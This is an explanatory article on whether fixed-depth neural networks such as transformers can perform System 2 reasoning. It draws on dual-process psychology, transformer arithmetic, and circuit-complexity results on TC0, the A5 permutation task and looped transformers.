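# Variable computation per prediction in neural networks, and the limits of fixed depth for System 2 reasoning

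## System 1, System 2 and the forward pass of a network

Variable computation is a neural network's ability to spend more computation on one prediction than on another. Most large language models lack this ability in the sense that they write text one small piece at a time and use the same stack of layers for every piece, whether the next word is obvious or is the answer to a hard problem. Each prediction takes one forward pass, which is a single run of the input through all of the layers. Some researchers argue that a network with a fixed number of layers can therefore imitate fast, intuitive thinking, which psychologists call System 1, but not slow, deliberate thinking, which they call System 2.

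### Two kinds of thinking

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) separates System 1 processes, which happen spontaneously and take little attention, from System 2 processes, which take effort, concentration and learned rules. Its example of System 1 is recognising a maths teacher's face when the teacher enters the classroom. Its example of System 2 is finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator. No answer comes to mind immediately, but a student who knows a method and is willing to work through it will arrive at 138.43.

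On other problems, the two systems give different answers. Suppose that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and that the bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball. What is the price of the ball? The answer that comes to mind first is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost only 90 cents more than the ball. If the ball costs *x*, then 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10, and *x* is 5 cents. This is the first of three items in Frederick's cognitive reflection test. Of the 3,428 people who took it, most of them American students, 33% got nothing right and 17% got all three. Even people who answered correctly had often written "10 cents" first and crossed it out, and Frederick never saw the reverse. People did much better on a problem with the same structure but less convenient numbers (a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more), presumably because it has no tempting wrong answer.

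The theory grew out of a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and the rule to test is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right cards to turn over are the A and the 7, since only an A without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose the A and the 3, or just the A. In a 1975 paper, Wason and Jonathan Evans concluded that people were unknowingly picking the cards the rule mentions, and that the reasons they gave were rationalisations. The term "dual process" first appeared in that paper's title, according to *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008).

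Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 as neutral names for grouping a dozen or so similar theories. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick then applied them to judgments of probability. In their account, System 1 supplies a quick answer, often by swapping the question for an easier one, and System 2 either endorses that answer, usually without much checking, or replaces it. Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels famous. Güss and Powell (2026) note that the theory remains among the most influential in cognitive psychology.

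### One system, two, or a continuum

People sometimes answer at once and sometimes only after effort, but psychologists disagree about whether two distinct kinds of process lie behind this. As theories multiplied, psychologists listed more contrasts between the two kinds, such as fast and slow, parallel and serial, unconscious and conscious, and associative and rule-based. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued against the whole scheme in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They restated their argument in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), a reply to their critics. They argued that no one has shown that conscious, inefficient, intentional and controllable processing go together, so no one should sort mental processes into two types on the assumption that they do.

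The forum essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relays the example of the bat-and-ball problem, where the thought "10 cents" is both uncontrollable and intentional. No experiment has made people think of 8 or 13 cents first, yet the thought comes only to someone who is trying to solve the problem. According to the usual lists of System 1 and System 2 properties, an uncontrollable process should also be unintentional.

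Evans and Stanovich, two of the theory's main proponents, had already conceded much of this in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They treat most of the listed properties, including speed and seriality, as typical but not required. They prefer the names Type 1 and Type 2 because "System 1" suggests a single system, and they think there are many. They define Type 2 as processing that uses working memory (the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about) and supports hypothetical thinking, in which a person reasons about an imagined situation while keeping it separate from beliefs about the real one. They agree with those who see a continuum that people vary continuously in how carefully they deliberate, but argue that this variation is within Type 2.

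Some of Evans and Stanovich's evidence comes from arguments in which logic and belief conflict. In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. When later experimenters put people under time pressure or gave them something to memorise at the same time, logical accuracy fell and the influence of belief rose. Evans and Stanovich argue that if the task had merely become harder, people would have guessed more, and the influence of both logic and belief could have shrunk. This is decent evidence that time pressure and distraction suppress something in particular. It seems to be weaker evidence against a single process that uses belief first and logic later.

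Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a defining feature can't be used to predict anything if it correlates with no other feature. This counts against the boldest form of the defence, put forward in 2018 by Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues, which holds that a dual-process theory needs only one dichotomy and no alignment of features. It counts less against the 2013 version, which predicts imperfect correlations between features.

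The psychologist Wim De Neys questions another assumption of many dual-process theories, that intuition cannot produce certain answers and so anyone who solves the bat-and-ball problem must have deliberated. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments that ask for two answers to each problem. People give the first as fast as they can, often while holding something else in memory, and the second after as much thought as they like. Those whose final answer is correct often gave the same answer the first time. Deliberation sometimes corrects a wrong intuition, but less often than the theories imply. In one large study of classic bias tasks, constraining deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%. De Neys grants that experimenters cannot be sure they have prevented all deliberation, because the theory sets no threshold at which intuition ends.

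De Neys also asks how a person knows when to start deliberating. The traditional answer, that System 2 starts when its answer conflicts with System 1's, is circular, since System 2 must already be running to have an answer. Engineers who want a network to use more computation on hard inputs face a similar problem, because the network has to detect that an input is hard before it has solved it.

None of this settles whether thinking involves two kinds of process or one that varies by degree. De Neys (2021) argues in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* that no good evidence decides the question, and that deciding it would not help psychologists understand the mechanisms of thought. A reply, *Reframing Single- and Dual-Process Theories as Cognitive Models* (2021), accepts this for the debate as traditionally framed, but not if the two theories are treated as claims about how to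 model cognition.

The analogy with neural networks can hold under either outcome, because it needs only the weaker claim that some problems take more successive steps than others. However, Evans and Stanovich regard speed and seriality, the properties that carry over most easily to a network, as mere correlates, so computing for longer does not by itself mean that a network is doing what they call Type 2 thinking. De Neys's results also give reason not to infer deliberation from a correct answer, since a person or a network may have learned to give that answer at once.

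### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that training has adjusted to reflect how the token is used. This vector's length is the model's width. The model also marks each token's position in the text.

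The vectors then pass through the layers in order. Each layer has two parts:

- **Attention** moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query of the current token with the key of each token up to and including that one, by computing *q*·*k*/√*m*, where *m* is the length of the key. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer takes the weighted sum of the values. Several such "heads" run side by side in one layer, each with its own matrices.
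- **The feedforward block** works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix.

Each part adds its result to the token's vector, so later layers refine the output of earlier ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The forward pass ends when softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A separate procedure then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text before the next pass begins.

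Tokens take in information only from earlier tokens, so a new token leaves the vectors of the old ones unchanged. The model therefore stores the keys and values of every past token at every layer and computes only the new token's path through the network, instead of recomputing the whole text. It can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it has to generate its own tokens one after another.

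Stored keys and values do not let a new token get around the limit on layers. At layer 40, a new token reads keys and values that earlier tokens produced at the same layer, from the output of layer 39. It can use results from an earlier token's higher layers only in its own higher layers. In a standard transformer, only the chosen token is passed from the top layer back to the bottom.

Depth is the number of layers that a computation passes through one after another. It limits serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors cannot shorten it. Width adds computation that can run in parallel, since a computer can work on all the numbers in a vector at the same time. If a model must answer the bat-and-ball question with the amount alone, everything it does between reading the end of the question and giving the amount has to fit into the depth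 of one pass. The model has the same depth available when it produces the "of" in "instead of".

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, is a useful example because its dimensions are public. It has 96 layers and a width *d* of 12,288. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are mostly matrix entries. Each layer has about 4*d*² parameters in its attention matrices and 8*d*² in its feedforward block, or roughly 1.8 billion in total. The 96 layers and the embeddings together have 175 billion parameters.

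The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. In a pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so GPT-3 uses around 350 billion FLOPs on every token. Comparing the new token with earlier ones takes additional computation, up to about 10 billion FLOPs at GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. The amount of arithmetic therefore grows with the length of the preceding text, but does not depend on how hard the next token is to predict. Many newer models have several alternative feedforward blocks, called experts, in each layer and send each token through a few of them. This usually changes which parameters a token uses, but not how many, and the number of layers stays the same.

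Researchers often compare models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them, as if it had been choosing evenly among four options each time. Lower perplexity is better. Because perplexity is an average over all tokens, and most of them are fairly easy to predict, a model can improve at the rare hard ones while its perplexity barely changes.

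### The labels in machine learning

Machine learning researchers began using the psychologists' terms in the late 2010s. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) compared a network that proposes moves in a board game to System 1, and a search through possible continuations to System 2. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal brought the terms to a much larger audience with a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". Bengio argued that deep learning had so far done best at System 1 tasks such as perception, and that the field should now work towards reasoning, planning and coping with situations unlike the training data.

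Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar distinction in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), but based it on procedure. In Mode-1, a network maps what the system perceives directly to an action. In Mode-2, the system considers a sequence of actions, predicts the results with a learned model of the world, scores them, and adjusts the sequence until the score is good enough. LeCun compared the modes to Kahneman's two systems, and added that a system could train its Mode-1 network on the results of Mode-2, much as a practised skill becomes automatic in people. Bengio was mostly concerned with what kind of knowledge a network should learn, whereas LeCun's Mode-2 can search for longer on a harder problem, so LeCun's account is closer to the claim that a fixed number of layers rules out System 2.

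## The argument that fixed depth rules out System 2 reasoning

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hard problems need more computation than easy ones.
2. System 2 thinking supplies the extra computation on demand.
3. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it provides the same number of successive steps for every input.
4. Therefore a single prediction, which comes from one forward pass, cannot receive System 2 treatment.

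Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models*, made a similar argument about models that predict the next text token or video frame. Their example is a person facing the most important business decision of their life, who would think about it for a long time rather than act on one fleeting thought. A model that makes each prediction in one forward pass has no equivalent of this long deliberation.

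In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, much the same group (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) later specified that they meant computation for each prediction separately. A language model can write a long answer, but it can't use more computation on one token of that answer than on another, because its depth and width are finite and its state changes only when a new token comes in. They think the same is true of most recurrent networks, which keep a running memory of the text but update it only when they read a new token.

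Yann LeCun made the argument to wider audiences. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) complained that large language models have a "constant number of computational steps between input and output", and listed System 2 reasoning among the things AI still lacked. In an interview the same month, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he argued that the computation an answer gets can be predicted by multiplying the size of the network by the number of tokens in the answer, whether the question is simple, complicated or impossible to answer. By contrast, he said, an experienced chess player can beat a beginner almost without thinking, but slows down to consider the options against another experienced player.

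LeCun and Gladstone's group both favour energy-based models as the alternative. These models score a candidate answer and keep adjusting it until the score is good. The argument against fixed depth doesn't depend on whether they work.

### The cost of one token

The count given above for GPT-3 works for any dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every token: about 2*N* FLOPs per token for *N* parameters, plus a term for attention. With *n* earlier tokens, *L* layers and a width of *d*, each layer spends about 2*nd* FLOPs on comparing the new token's query with the stored keys, and another 2*nd* on adding up the values. The total is roughly

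FLOPs per token ≈ 2*N* + 4*Lnd*.

In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the parameters account for 16 billion FLOPs per token, and attention adds about half a million for each token of context. Attention therefore adds 0.5 billion FLOPs, or 3%, after 1,000 tokens, and equals the 16 billion at around 30,000 tokens. The formula accounts for model size and context length but has no term for how difficult the next token is to predict.

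Now suppose that a user asks this model for 4,817 × 6,392 without writing out any steps, and that it writes one digit per token. The answer is 30,790,264. The last digit is relatively easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Since 7 × 2 = 14, the product ends in 4. The thousands digit is harder because it depends on four products of digits, which add up to 125, and a carry of 5 from the columns to the right, which must be worked out first in the school method. The total is 130, so the digit is 0. If the factors had 20 digits each, the middle column would have 20 products and a larger carry.

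The model uses 32 layers and about 16 billion FLOPs to predict that 0. It uses the same number of layers and almost the same number of FLOPs for the final 4 and for a "the" in the next sentence. The "the" takes very slightly more FLOPs because more text comes before it.

In the mixture-of-experts models described above, *N* in the formula is the number of parameters active on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, so it needs around 6 billion FLOPs per token instead of 60 billion. This reduces the computation a large model needs but does not make the model deeper.

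### How uneven the need is

Du, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Token Cost?*, tried to measure how much computation each token needs. They had a 72-billion-parameter model answer maths and programming problems, and kept the correct answers. Then they gave fifteen models of different sizes the text before each token, and looked for the smallest model whose top prediction matched that token. In one model family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, reproduced 92% to 95% of the tokens. The 10% of tokens that needed the most computation accounted for 64% to 80% of the total, depending on the benchmark and model family. Different families also agreed to some extent on which tokens needed more computation.

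This is good evidence that some tokens need more computation than others, though it compares models of different sizes, and a bigger model has more knowledge as well as more layers. But when the smallest model had to write the whole response itself, its accuracy was 54 percentage points below that of the 72-billion-parameter model, presumably because the few tokens it gets wrong are often the ones that decide the answer.

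The first premise is also too broad. Some questions are hard because the answer is obscure. If a model never learned who was mayor of a small town in 1950, extra computation will not produce the name. *CODA* (2026) describes a method for training models to write more on harder questions, and its explanation of the method assumes that harder questions gain at least as much from extra tokens as easier ones. That assumption is plausible for maths, but less so for trivia.

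Difficulty also depends on who is solving the problem. *CODA* defines it relative to the current model, so the same question can become easier during training. Human examples include LeCun's chess player and the people in De Neys's experiments who solved reasoning problems correctly on a hurried first attempt. A person's need for System 2 on a problem is therefore weak evidence that a network can't solve it in one pass. The premise holds best for problems that take many dependent steps by every known method.

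### Saving computation and adding steps

The third premise isn't enough to show that fixed depth rules out System 2 reasoning. A network that can't vary its computation can still solve every problem it meets if it has enough layers for the hardest one, though it wastes computation on the easy ones. To show that the network is incapable and not just inefficient, the argument must establish that some problems need more successive steps than the network has layers. Complexity theorists have proved results of this kind, some of them conditional on unproved assumptions.

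Researchers use "variable computation" for three different things, which differ in whether they help with such problems.

Attention takes more computation as the context grows. When the text before a token grows from 1,000 tokens to 30,000, the model in the example above does nearly twice as much arithmetic for that token. Each layer makes more comparisons in parallel, but the token still passes through 32 layers.

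Some methods move computation between tokens but keep a fixed maximum per token. If a 32-layer model can stop after 8 layers on "the", it saves about three-quarters of the 16 billion FLOPs of a full pass, but a hard digit still gets at most 32 layers. The same limit applies when a system switches between whole models. Du and colleagues sent the tokens that their smallest model could reproduce to that model, and the rest to the 72-billion-parameter one. On 500 maths problems this reached 69.6% accuracy in a projected 5.1 seconds per problem, against 68.4% and 7.6 seconds for the best method that used the small model's confidence to decide. They chose between models using measurements that a real system wouldn't have in advance, so the result shows how much could be saved. No token received more computation than the large model could give it. Developers could use such savings to build a deeper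 model, but the added layers, rather than the reallocation, would extend what it can solve.

The remaining meaning is extra serial steps beyond the usual depth. A model that runs a hard token through its 32 layers twice uses about 32 billion FLOPs on it, and the computation is 64 layers deep. *DND* (2025) describes a similar method, in which the model selects critical tokens and processes them again. It contrasts this with token pruning, which discards unimportant tokens and so belongs with the methods that save computation. Only extra serial steps raise the limit on what a model can solve, and the limit remains, though higher, if there is a maximum number of repeats.

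### Tokens, answers and the meaning of System 2

Even if the argument is right about a single prediction, a single prediction may not be the right unit for judging reasoning. In LeCun's own formula, computation is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens before giving a number has run 1,000 forward passes to reach it. The model also feeds each written token back into its bottom layer as input, which is why many researchers reply that chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning written as text, supplies the missing serial steps.

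Models can also learn to vary how much reasoning they write. *e1* (2025) describes a method for training models to control their reasoning effort, tested on models with 1.5 billion parameters. The trained model wrote less on easier problems and used only about 20% of its tokens on half of the problems.

Gladstone and colleagues answer that if one step of the reasoning needs more computation than a forward pass provides, the model may get that step wrong and build on the mistake. This risk is real mostly when the model can't split the step into smaller ones, or doesn't do so. The argument from fixed depth therefore seems to fail for language models that can write any amount of text before answering. It still holds when a model has to answer immediately, and for networks that don't produce text.

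Another way to resist the argument is to deny that System 2 consists in variable effort. Evans and Stanovich, as described above, define it by working memory and hypothetical thinking, and treat slowness as a common accompaniment. Gladstone and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still debate whether computation at the time of use captures what psychologists mean by System 2. They prefer the term anyway, as a broad label that newcomers can understand, and give it a definition of their own:

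STT(*x*, *θ*, *F*) = E[*P*(*x*, *θ*, *F*) / *P*(*x*, *θ*, *F*₀) − 1].

Here *P* is the performance of model *θ* on input *x* when it runs *F* function evaluations, *F*₀ is the smallest number that yields a valid prediction, and E is the average over inputs. If extra computation raises accuracy from 40% to 50% on average, the System 2 thinking score is about 0.25. A standard transformer making one prediction cannot run more than *F*₀ evaluations, so the argument's conclusion becomes true almost by definition. The definition also differs from ordinary usage, because someone who thinks hard about the bat-and-ball problem and still answers 10 cents has deliberated but would score zero.

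In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun gives a more demanding description of System 2: using a mental model of the world to plan a sequence of actions in an unfamiliar situation. LeCun says that a "pure LLM" does no search, but grants that some newer systems do, by generating many candidate answers and having a second network pick the best. On this account, extra computation is a by-product of searching for a good plan, so running a network's layers more times would not be enough to qualify as System 2.

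Variable computation isn't sufficient for Gladstone and colleagues either. It is one of three requirements that they set for System 2 thinking:

- **Dynamic allocation of computation.** The model can spend more on a harder prediction, as people generally take longer to decide on a change of career than on lunch.
- **Modelling uncertainty.** The model can tell how unsure it is before committing itself. Language models can do this to some extent with their probabilities for the next token, so the requirement is mainly aimed at continuous data such as video, where there is no finite list of options to give probabilities to.
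- **Verification of predictions.** The model can judge how good a candidate prediction is, and use this to choose between candidates or to stop early.

De Neys raised the problem of how people can know that a question needs more thought before they have thought about it. One way for a model to avoid this problem is to check its current answer and continue until an answer passes, so that it doesn't have to predict the question's difficulty. This only works if the check is reliable. Gladstone and colleagues argue that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one, as with a route through a maze.

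Gladstone and colleagues also say that their list of requirements for System 2 reasoning is incomplete. Their 2024 paper included a fourth requirement, that a model's predictions affect its internal state. The 2025 paper drops this from the main list, and its appendix adds the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways. So by their own account, a model with variable computation would meet only some of the requirements.

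### Four questions for each remedy

Researchers have proposed many ways to give networks variable computation, and four questions help to compare them.

1. **Does it add serial steps?** If it doesn't, it may make a model cheaper or faster, but it doesn't answer the argument.

2. **Who or what chooses the amount?** The developer can fix it, the user can set it, or the model can decide. In 2024, Gladstone and colleagues objected to pause tokens, which give a language model extra passes before it continues, on the grounds that the model can't tell when it has computed enough. The timing of the decision matters as well. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, compared models that choose a token's number of iterations at the start with models that decide after each iteration whether to stop. The early choices relied on fixed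 features of the input, while the step-by-step ones followed the progress of the computation more closely.

3. **Does it act per token or per answer?** A longer written answer gives the model more passes in total without changing what any single pass can do. Extra layers for a chosen token make that one prediction deeper.

4. **Does it still help beyond the amounts seen in training?** If it doesn't, the method has replaced one fixed limit with a higher one. Gladstone and colleagues note that diffusion models, which build up an output by removing noise in steps, typically gain nothing from more steps than they had in training. The models that Moosa and colleagues trained learned to use more iterations on harder problems without anyone labelling the difficulty. On inputs larger than those in training, they used more iterations still, and failed anyway.

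## What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists study how the resources a problem requires grow with the size of the input, so their methods are useful for studying what a network with a fixed number of layers can't do. Their results support a limited version of the argument from fixed depth. If a widely believed conjecture is true, there are fairly simple problems that no fixed-depth transformer can solve once the input is long enough.

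### Circuits and their depth

In complexity theory, a circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Each gate receives bits (0s and 1s) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its only input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures serial computation, as the number of layers does in a neural network.

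Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each length *n*. They usually let circuit size grow no faster than a polynomial such as *n*² or *n*³. They also require the family to be uniform, which means a simple program can generate the circuit for any *n*. Otherwise a designer could build in answers that no program could compute.

Four classes of problems matter here, and each contains the ones above it:

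| Class | What can solve its problems | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same circuits plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two numbers |
| NC1 | Circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to log *n* | Evaluating a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) |
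| P | Programs that finish in a polynomial number of steps | Evaluating an arbitrary circuit |

AC0 is known to be smaller than TC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute the majority function. No one has proved that TC0, NC1 and P differ from one another. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists even TC0 = P as an open question.

A problem can be in TC0 even if the familiar method for solving it takes many dependent steps. The school method for multiplying 4,817 by 6,392, for example, handles carries one after another, but a circuit can work them out in parallel. When it adds two numbers, it checks for all columns at once whether some column to the right produces a carry and every column in between passes it on. Multiplication involves adding many numbers, which majority gates make possible in constant depth. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang,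 2024) also lists division and the product of *n* numbers among the operations in TC0.

### From a transformer to a circuit

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They did this by building a threshold circuit (one with majority gates or similar counting gates) that simulates the transformer layer by layer.

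They assumed that each token's vector has at most *c* log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the number of tokens and *c* is a constant. This is enough to store any token's position, but not enough to store the whole input in one vector. A function of *c* log₂ *n* bits has only *n*ᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit can store it as a lookup table, with one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each bit of the answer. Including the NOT gates, the table has depth 3 and size polynomial in *n*.

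The circuit imitates one layer in five stages:

1. For every pair of tokens, a lookup table gives the attention score. All pairs run in parallel, at a depth of 3.
2. For each token, the circuit adds up its *n* scores. This is where it needs threshold gates. The depth is a constant, *a*.
3. Another table divides each score by that total and multiplies the result by the vector of the token that the score refers to, at a depth of 3.
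4. The circuit adds up these weighted vectors, at a depth of *a*.
5. A last table combines the results of the attention heads with the token's own vector and applies the feedforward block, at a depth of 3.

Each layer thus becomes a piece of circuit with a depth of 9 + 2*a*. The initial embedding takes a depth of 3, so a transformer with *D* layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2*a*)*D*.

For 32 layers, the circuit depth is 291 + 64*a*. This does not depend on the input length *n*, so a longer input makes the circuit larger but no deeper, which places the transformer in TC0.

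The lookup tables would be far too large to build. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, so a table for it would have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rows. The theorem allows this because *c* can be any constant. Chiang's proof avoids such tables by using circuits that do the arithmetic directly.

Chiang also showed that the result doesn't depend on low precision. A transformer can use a number of bits that grows polynomially with *n*, such as a million bits per number for a 1,000-token input, and still solve only problems in TC0. That is far more than any real model uses, so slightly more careful arithmetic would not remove the limit. The result doesn't cover unlimited precision, which some earlier proofs that transformers can run any program relied on.

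Real models use 16 or 32 bits of precision, however long the text is. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, such transformers are limited to AC0, an even weaker class than TC0. But with a fixed number of bits, a model can't spread its attention evenly over an arbitrarily long text, so theorists generally find log *n* bits a more informative assumption. With log *n* bits and a width that can grow polynomially with *n*, a transformer can solve everything in TC0, so the TC0 bound is close to exact.

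The theorem covers only a single forward pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that writes tokens and reads them back. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that every architecture as parallel as the transformer has a similar limit. If so, developers face a tradeoff, because parallelism also makes it practical to train very large models.

### Keeping track of five objects

Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges five cups in a row, and the problem is to work out where each cup ends up. Each rearrangement is a permutation. Researchers usually restrict the problem to A5, the 60 permutations that an even number of swaps can produce. In the A5 task, a model reads a sequence of these permutations and gives the running product, which is the combined effect of all the permutations so far.

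Write 23145 for the permutation that moves the cup in place 1 to place 2, the cup in place 2 to place 3 and the cup in place 3 to place 1, and leaves the other two where they are. The obvious way to combine eight permutations is to apply them in order, which takes seven successive combinations. But the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same, so neighbours can be paired off:

| Stage | Permutations, in order |
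| --- | --- |
| Input | 23145, 12453, 21435, 32541, 23451, 14352, 54321, 34125 |
| After round 1 | 24153, 23451, 43521, 52143 |
| After round 2 | 35214, 41325 |
| After round 3 | 35142 |

For example, the first two permutations move cup 2 to place 3 and then to place 4, so the second digit of their product is 4. The pairs in each round don't depend on each other, so one layer, or a small block of layers, can combine them all in parallel. Eight permutations take three rounds, 1,024 take ten, and *n* take log₂ *n*, rounded up. If a layer could combine *k* neighbours at once, the product would take fewer rounds, but the number of rounds would still grow with *n*.

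Some similar problems don't need growing depth. Whether a light is on after someone has flipped its switch *n* times depends only on whether *n* is odd or even, and majority gates can count in constant depth. Counting isn't enough for A5 because the order of the permutations matters, and A5 can't be broken down into parts simple enough to handle by counting. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the A5 problem is as hard as any problem in NC1. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve it for every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists believe they differ, in which case no constant number of layers is enough, but it wouldn't follow that the depth has to grow as fast as log *n*.

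The A5 task involves recognising a regular language, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can identify in one reading from left to right. Here the machine needs 60 states, one for each permutation. As Chiang notes, every regular language is either as hard as A5 or easy enough for a fixed-depth transformer with an idealised form of attention. Whether such a transformer can keep track of a changing state therefore depends on how the changes combine.

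### Letting depth grow with the input

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) analysed looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times. They proved that these models can recognise regular languages and solve graph connectivity if the number of repetitions grows as log₂ *n*.

For any regular language, a network can recognise strings of length *n* with a block of eight layers repeated ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times, followed by nine final layers. (The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.) The same weights work for every input length. Coordinating the repetitions requires some arithmetic on each token's position, and much of the proof shows that seven ordinary layers can divide small whole numbers. If the layers don't have to share weights, a shallower network with 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers is enough.

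Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points (vertices) in a network of links (edges). It resembles multi-step reasoning because an edge from A to B can stand for "A implies B", which makes a route a chain of implications. It is at least as hard as the problems in NC1, so a fixed-depth transformer can't solve it in general if TC0 ≠ NC1.

The looped transformer finds routes between vertices by doubling the maximum route length in each round. It starts with the pairs of vertices that are linked directly. In each round, it checks every pair of vertices *i* and *j* for a vertex *k* such that it has already found routes from *i* to *k* and from *k* to *j*. After one round it has found all routes of up to two edges, after two rounds all routes of up to four, and after ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ rounds all routes in a graph with *n* vertices. Each round takes two layers,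 and the whole computation takes 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 layers.

These formulas also show what a network of fixed depth can do. With 32 layers, the condition for regular languages is

4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 ≤ 32,

so ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ can be at most 6.75. Since it has to be a whole number, it can be at most 6, and the longest input is 2⁶ = 64 tokens. The paper's introduction gives 107 tokens, which is 2 to the power of 6.75 and leaves out the rounding. For 80 layers the difference is between 262,144 tokens and the paper's 440,000. Either way, the numbers are guarantees and not limits. Some 32-layer transformer can handle every input of up to 64 tokens, and a better design might handle much longer ones.

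For graph connectivity, 32 layers are enough for a graph with 128 vertices, and 80 layers are enough for one with 2.1 billion. The paper calls the limits at 80 layers "practically unbounded", but this is true only of depth. The construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, one for each combination of vertices *i*, *k* and *j*. A graph with 128 vertices needs about 2.1 million blank tokens, and one with 2.1 billion vertices needs roughly 10²⁸.

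### Depth against width

A wider network does more arithmetic per layer, but Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this doesn't make up for a lack of depth at any reasonable width. If the depth is fixed and the width grows polynomially with the input length, a transformer still solves only problems in TC0. The same is true if it gets polynomially many blank tokens. A fixed-depth transformer could solve the A5 problem only if its width grew faster than any polynomial, again assuming TC0 ≠ NC1.

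They also tested this by training ordinary transformers on 100 million A5 sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. One series had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and a width between 128 and 1,024. For each size they took the best of several training runs, and measured the longest prefix *n* at which the model was still at least 95% accurate. Two simple formulas fit the results well:

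- depth = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8 (*r*² = 0.93)
- *n* = 7.2 log₂ width − 41.7 (*r*² = 0.98)

Here *r*² is the share of the variation that the formula accounts for. Doubling the sequence length required about five more layers, while doubling the width added only about seven permutations. Both formulas give about 23 permutations where the series overlap, at 6 layers and a width of 512.

According to the formulas, reaching 100 permutations would take about 16 layers at a width of 512, or 6 layers at a width of about 840,000. By the parameter count used earlier for GPT-3, the first model would have roughly 50 million parameters and the second roughly 50 trillion. Merrill and Sabharwal tested only four widths, all far below 840,000, so that figure is at best a rough indication. But the advantage of depth is so large that the exact numbers hardly matter. The depth formula also gives almost 1,000 permutations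 for a 32-layer model, far more than the 64 that the proof guarantees.

The paper also compares looping with chain of thought. A transformer that writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log *n* is still limited to TC0, because a chain that short can take only polynomially many forms. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for instance, have 1,024 possible combinations. A circuit can try every combination in parallel and keep the one the transformer would have written. A chain must grow faster than log *n* to exceed TC0, and much longer chains do exceed it.

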